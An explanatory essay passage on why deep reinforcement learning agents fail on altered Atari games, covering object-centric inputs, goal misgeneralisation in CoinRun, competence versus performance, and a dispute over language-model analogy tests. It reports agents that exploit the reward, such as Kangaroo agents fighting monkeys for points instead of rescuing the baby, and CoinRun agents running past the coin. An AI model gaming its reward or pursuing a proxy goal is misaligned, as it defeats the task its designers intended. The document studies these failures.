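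It is less clear how DQN relied on the shields. It may have used them to position its cannon, in which case it should now stand one or three pixels too far to the right. Or it may have learned long sequences of moves that go wrong as soon as a single shot hits a shield it used to miss. A recording of the cannon's position would show which explanation is right, because the error would stay constant in the first case and grow in the second.

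Freeway is another game where we would learn more from a recording than from the score. The chicken can move only up and down, and people crossed easily when the cars stood still, so a player who holds the up key should do very well. The agents that never got across cannot have been moving steadily forward. They may have been waiting for nearby cars to pass, which makes sense in traffic but doesn't help when the cars never move. That would also explain why C51, PPO and MDQN crossed easily when the cars had stopped at the edge of the road. But this is a guess, and DQN and i-DQN still did badly in that version.

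### Unfamiliar situations and the speed of relearning

A new situation doesn't always hurt an agent. In one StarGunner variation, the flying enemies stay still. IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000 and DQN's from 59,000 to 235,000, while PPO's fell from 29,000 to 4,000. People didn't play this version. The gains show that some trained policies can benefit from a simplification that was absent from their training, so novelty alone is a weak explanation for a collapse in score. The experimenter has to show that the agent also fails in similar situations in the unaltered game.

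The new policies that Delfosse and colleagues trained on the variations in their 2024 pilot help to rule out the explanation that the images contain too little information to win. In Pong, the original PPO agents scored 16.0 in the ordinary game and −12.6 against the freezing opponent, while new agents trained against that opponent scored 18.1. The original agents had not learned to use the information because they had no reason to.

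The original agents could also continue training on the variation. Psychologists measure how much someone has retained by how much faster they relearn it, and the same can be done here:

savings = 1 − (training the old policy needs / training a new policy needs)

If the old policy needs 2 million frames to reach a certain score on the variation and a new policy needs 10 million, the savings are 0.8. High savings suggest that much of what the agent had learned still applies, as we would expect if only the colours confused it. Savings near 0 suggest that the agent has to learn the task from scratch, and a negative value would mean that its earlier learning slows it down. The measure is not decisive, because an agent that used a shortcut in Pong still knows how to move a paddle and may relearn quickly too.

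In the pilot's Freeway experiment, C51 agents that chose an action on every frame failed to learn the ordinary game in 10 million steps. Other agents trained for the first 7 million steps on a version with stopped cars, where they found the reward in under a million steps. They then learned to avoid traffic in the remaining 3 million. Their skill at crossing carried over from the easy game to the hard one, although trained agents in the 2025 study mostly failed when moved from a harder game to an easier one.

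### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

If an agent failed because it could not recognise a repainted boxer, an agent that is given the boxers' positions should not fail. Object-centric agents allow this comparison. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) give agents a *mask*, an image whose background a program has removed. An object mask keeps the look of each object. A binary mask replaces every object with a plain white rectangle, so colour changes cannot reach the network.

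The Atari study tested both kinds on the altered games. All the agents in the table learned with PPO and had no further training on the variations.

| Game and change | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the player's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → 80 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 216 → 99 | 259 → 256 |
| River Raid: the colours change | 16,186 → 368 | 7,948 → 7,638 | 7,958 → 7,850 |
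| Pong: the opponent freezes | 18 → −15 | 18 → 12 | 19 → 12 |
| Boxing: the boxers switch positions | 99 → 57 | 94 → −53 | 96 → −65 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 1,656 → 0 | 732 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 112 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 |

In the three games where only colours changed, scores drop less when the network receives less information about colour. Agents evidently don't need colour to play these games well, and the pixel agents' scores collapsed because of how their networks processed the image. The pixel agents may have had a sound strategy that they could no longer apply.

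That explanation doesn't apply to most of the other changes. In Freeway, a binary mask shows where the cars are just as well when they are stopped, yet the agents made no crossings. The same goes for Seaquest and Kangaroo. When the boxers switched positions, the mask agents did much worse than the pixel agent, so masks can also make an agent more dependent on location. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the mask agents trained for 40 million frames and the pixel agents for 200 million.

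Other object-centric agents in the study did somewhat better. SCoBots, which choose actions with a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about the objects), lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games.

#### Pong with the opponent frozen or hidden

The paper on masks includes a more revealing test, which compares six kinds of input on Pong, including a numerical list of each object's position.

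| Input | Ordinary Pong | Opponent freezes | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Masks shaded by type of object | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| A separate mask for each type | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object positions | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The agents with the list received the ball's exact position, yet they lost almost every point when the opponent froze. Errors in locating the ball can't explain those losses, and strange input can't either, because each number on the list was of an ordinary size and only the combination was new. This is the strongest evidence in any of these studies that agents learned a true shortcut.

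Agents with masks played perfectly when the opponent was hidden, so they did not need to see it. Most of them still lost points when the opponent froze. Hiding the opponent presumably changes only the picture, while freezing it also changes where the ball comes from, so these agents may have lost points because the shots were unfamiliar rather than because they lacked a cue. The interval for binary masks runs from −2 to 20, so some episodes went well and others badly.

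Blüml and colleagues suggest that masks help because a convolutional network favours things that are close together on the screen, and the ball is close to the agent's paddle when the agent has to hit it. Whatever the reason, an agent can have perfect information about objects and still learn the wrong relation between them.

#### Positions relative to the player

Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, looked at how the list states positions. The usual list measures them from a corner of the screen. Theirs measures them from an *anchor*, normally the player. If an object is at x and the player at p, the agent receives x − p. Moving the whole picture by t pixels changes nothing, because

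(x + t) − (p + t) = x − p.

In one study, researchers trained agents on 13 Atari games and shifted the picture on ten of them without altering the game. A PPO agent trained from pixels lost 88% of its score. An agent with a transformer network lost 50% when positions were measured from the corner and about 1% when they were measured from the player. Shifting the picture doesn't change positions relative to the player, so the 1% result is mainly a check. The 88% and 50% losses show that those agents' responses depended on where objects appeared on the screen, even though what matters in the game is where objects are relative to each other.

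On altered games from HackAtari, the same transformer lost 30% with corner positions and 4% with relative ones. PPO from pixels lost only 7% on these games, but the 2025 study found that PPO lost more than half its margin on 13 of 15 games. The two studies used different variations, training times and ways of calculating the loss. Their contrasting results are a good reason not to quote any single percentage as PPO's brittleness.

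How well relative positions work also depends on the choice of anchor. In a simple game of tag, the agent made 22.4 catches per episode when the anchor was the player and 1.4 when it was a fixed landmark. A person chose the anchor, so some of the resulting robustness reflects what the designers knew about the game, not only what the agent learned.

### Kangaroo paid agents to fight

In Kangaroo, the agent received every object's position through binary masks and its score still fell to 0, so perception is unlikely to be the cause. The rewards are a better explanation. Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys earns 4.5 times as many points as rescuing the baby, which is the goal given in the game's manual. Punching is also much easier to discover by trial and error, because the monkeys come to the player while the baby is at the top of a long climb.

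They then trained agents on a version without enemies in which the kangaroo starts each attempt on a random floor, sometimes close to the baby. These agents did learn to reach the baby. PPO's networks can therefore represent at least the last part of the route, and ordinary training failed because it didn't give agents a chance to discover the reward. An earlier experiment instead rewarded the kangaroo for progress towards the baby, and Delfosse and colleagues say they reproduced its results.

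Seaquest seems similar. Agents trained on the ordinary game usually shoot enemies until the oxygen runs out. When the oxygen never ran out, agents also learned to collect groups of divers, which is how to score once the enemies are gone.

Such an agent learned to do what the score rewarded. It never went to the baby, so it would be odd to say that it found a shortcut there. The failure shows that the score poorly reflects the task in the manual and that the agent had not learned to climb, but not that it had learned to fight for the wrong reasons.

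People may have had another advantage in Kangaroo. The Atari study's sample briefing page, which is for Freeway, describes the aim of the game as well as the controls. If the Kangaroo page did the same, people knew about the baby before they started, whereas the agents had only the points to go by.

### Running past the coin

An agent can also keep its skills and use them for the wrong purpose. The standard example comes from CoinRun, the game with generated levels described earlier. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end, then put the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over the obstacles and avoided the monsters, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

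The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent's abilities carry over to the new situation but its goal does not. "Goal" here means the outcome that the policy reliably brings about. In training, getting the coin and reaching the end were the same event, so rewarding one also rewarded the other. The opponent's paddle created a similar ambiguity, but about how to locate the ball rather than where to go.

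Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately: levels where the agent died or got stuck, and levels where it reached the end without the coin. Suppose two agents each get the coin on 40 of 100 levels. The first dies on the remaining 60, while the second dies on only five and reaches the end without the coin on 55. They have the same score, but the first has much more trouble with the obstacles.

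The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place on some of the levels. The agents ran past the coin less often as the share of these levels grew, and even a small share made a clear difference. This supports the view that the original agents could fetch the coin but had no reason to learn to look for it.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists have long distinguished *competence*, what someone knows or is able to do, from *performance*, what they show under particular conditions. A fluent speaker who is tired can make grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He argues that a machine's strange errors may come from superficial limits on its performance, and that researchers should rule this out before concluding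 that it lacks an ability.

His remedies are to give machines some human limits, to give people some of the machine's limits, and to adapt the task to each side. Showing people the PPO agents' small greyscale images would be an example of the second.

One can excuse any failure by supposing that the agent had the ability but was prevented from showing it. That claim needs its own evidence, such as a condition in which the same agent does show the ability. For the repainted games, retraining only the first layers of the network would be a fair test. For Kangaroo without monkeys, nobody has reported a condition in which agents trained on the ordinary game climb to the baby.

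The philosopher Cameron Buckner goes further in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, accusing critics of holding machines to a standard that people don't meet. He calls this bias *anthropofabulation*, which means defining an ability by the human example and then exaggerating how well humans do. He answers several complaints about neural networks, including that they are brittle and that they exploit the reward instead of learning real solutions.

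What people learn can also fail to carry over when a task changes. People in the redrawn platform game trusted pictures that no longer meant anything, and strong chess players missed a quick win because they knew a slower one. Similarly, a person who learns a safe route through one maze of Ms. Pac-Man has not learned to navigate mazes in general.

But a paired study answers Buckner's objection well as far as scores are concerned, because it compares agents with what real people, most of them mediocre players, did in the same game on the same day. The objection has more force against what researchers inferred from the scores. They altered the games to find out whether agents chose the right actions for the right reasons, and then took people's steady scores as a sign that people did, but nobody checked. Some people may have kept their scores because the changes happened not to affect their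 own shortcuts.

### Letter strings in altered alphabets

The same question came up in a dispute about language models and letter puzzles. In one such puzzle, abcd changes to abce, and the solver must say what ijkl should change to. Most people answer ijkm, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023) that GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on several kinds of analogy, including puzzles like this one.

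In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and GPT models letter-string puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. For example, if the alphabet begins m, q, a, t, z and mqa changes to mqt, then qat should change to qaz, because the last letter moves forward one place. The new order was printed with each puzzle, so nobody had to memorise it. People did about as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet, while the GPT models' scores fell. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models' ability was less general than people's and relied on similarity to their training data.

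Webb and colleagues agreed that the scores fell but disputed the explanation. They replied that the shuffled puzzles also require the solver to count along an unfamiliar list, which language models do badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run a program to do the counting, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people did. On this view, the models could reason by analogy, but their difficulty with counting lowered their scores.

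Lewis and Mitchell had anticipated part of this objection. They asked the models which letter comes next in a shuffled alphabet, and the models mostly answered correctly. But naming one neighbour is easier than keeping track of several letters while looking for a pattern, so the check doesn't settle the question. The program doesn't settle it either, because it shows only that GPT-4 can find the rule with help counting. People needed no such help, and a model with a program is a different system from the model alone.

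Both sides accepted people's scores. An experiment advanced the argument by removing one suspected obstacle while leaving the puzzle unchanged, just as binary masks removed colour from Boxing.

### A steady score does not prove competence either

Each variation leaves most of the game unchanged, including most of the cues an agent might misuse. When the blocks in Breakout were turned red, PPO's score rose from 391 to 413. An experimenter who ran only that test would have called PPO robust, but turning the ball red showed that it wasn't.

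Several variations are better than one, and a small calculation shows by how much. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to rely on a shortcut or not, that each variation has a 30% chance of exposing a shortcut, and that an agent without one always passes. After one passed test, the probability that the agent uses a shortcut is still 41% (0.7 / 1.7). After five, it is 14%, because

0.7⁵ / (1 + 0.7⁵) = 0.168 / 1.168.

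The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Five colour changes are not independent tests, because one way of processing images may work under all of them. The calculation also fails if the agent's developers trained it on similar variations. Blüml and colleagues expect such training to become a problem for HackAtari as more researchers use it.

A high score on the original game can also hide gaps in what an agent learned. In the mask experiments, a program removed the background from Ms. Pac-Man, including the maze. Agents with object masks still scored 5,880, against 3,174 for an agent that saw the whole screen. They can only have learned where the walls were by bumping into them during training. In the Atari study, another set of agents with object masks scored 5,195 in the original maze but 281 in a new one, close to the 202 of random play. A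 person who could not see the walls would have struggled there too, so the low score is weak evidence of brittleness. The high score is more informative, because it shows that an agent can do well at a maze game without being able to read the maze's layout from the screen.

In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a comparable gap in agents that learn partly from imagined play. Such an agent trains a world model to predict the game and practises inside it, while collecting new experience from the real game to correct the model. To check whether agents that win this way have good models of Pong, Lu and colleagues froze the finished world models of five agents, trained a new policy from scratch inside each, and tested the new policies in the real game.

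| Agent | Its own policy | New policy trained in its frozen world model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

All five new policies lost heavily. The researchers also let an outside policy play inside the frozen models, where balls vanished, turned round in mid-air or passed through paddles. The agents' own policies had produced normal-looking games in the same models, presumably because they stayed in situations the models had learned to predict.

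Lu and colleagues trained each of the five original agents only once, and a beginner's policy tests a model in unusual ways. But the gap also appears in games other than Pong. For the four agents they tested on 26 Atari games, policies from the frozen models did worse on at least 22.

One explanation is that a world model may be good enough to help with practice while fresh experience keeps correcting it, even if it isn't a reliable copy of the game. Freezing the models at different stages of training gave mixed support for this idea. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse after the freeze, but Simulus did not.

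Four of the five original agents beat the opponent at Pong by a wide margin. Their scores are good evidence that they can win the ordinary game, but not that they can predict where the ball will go.
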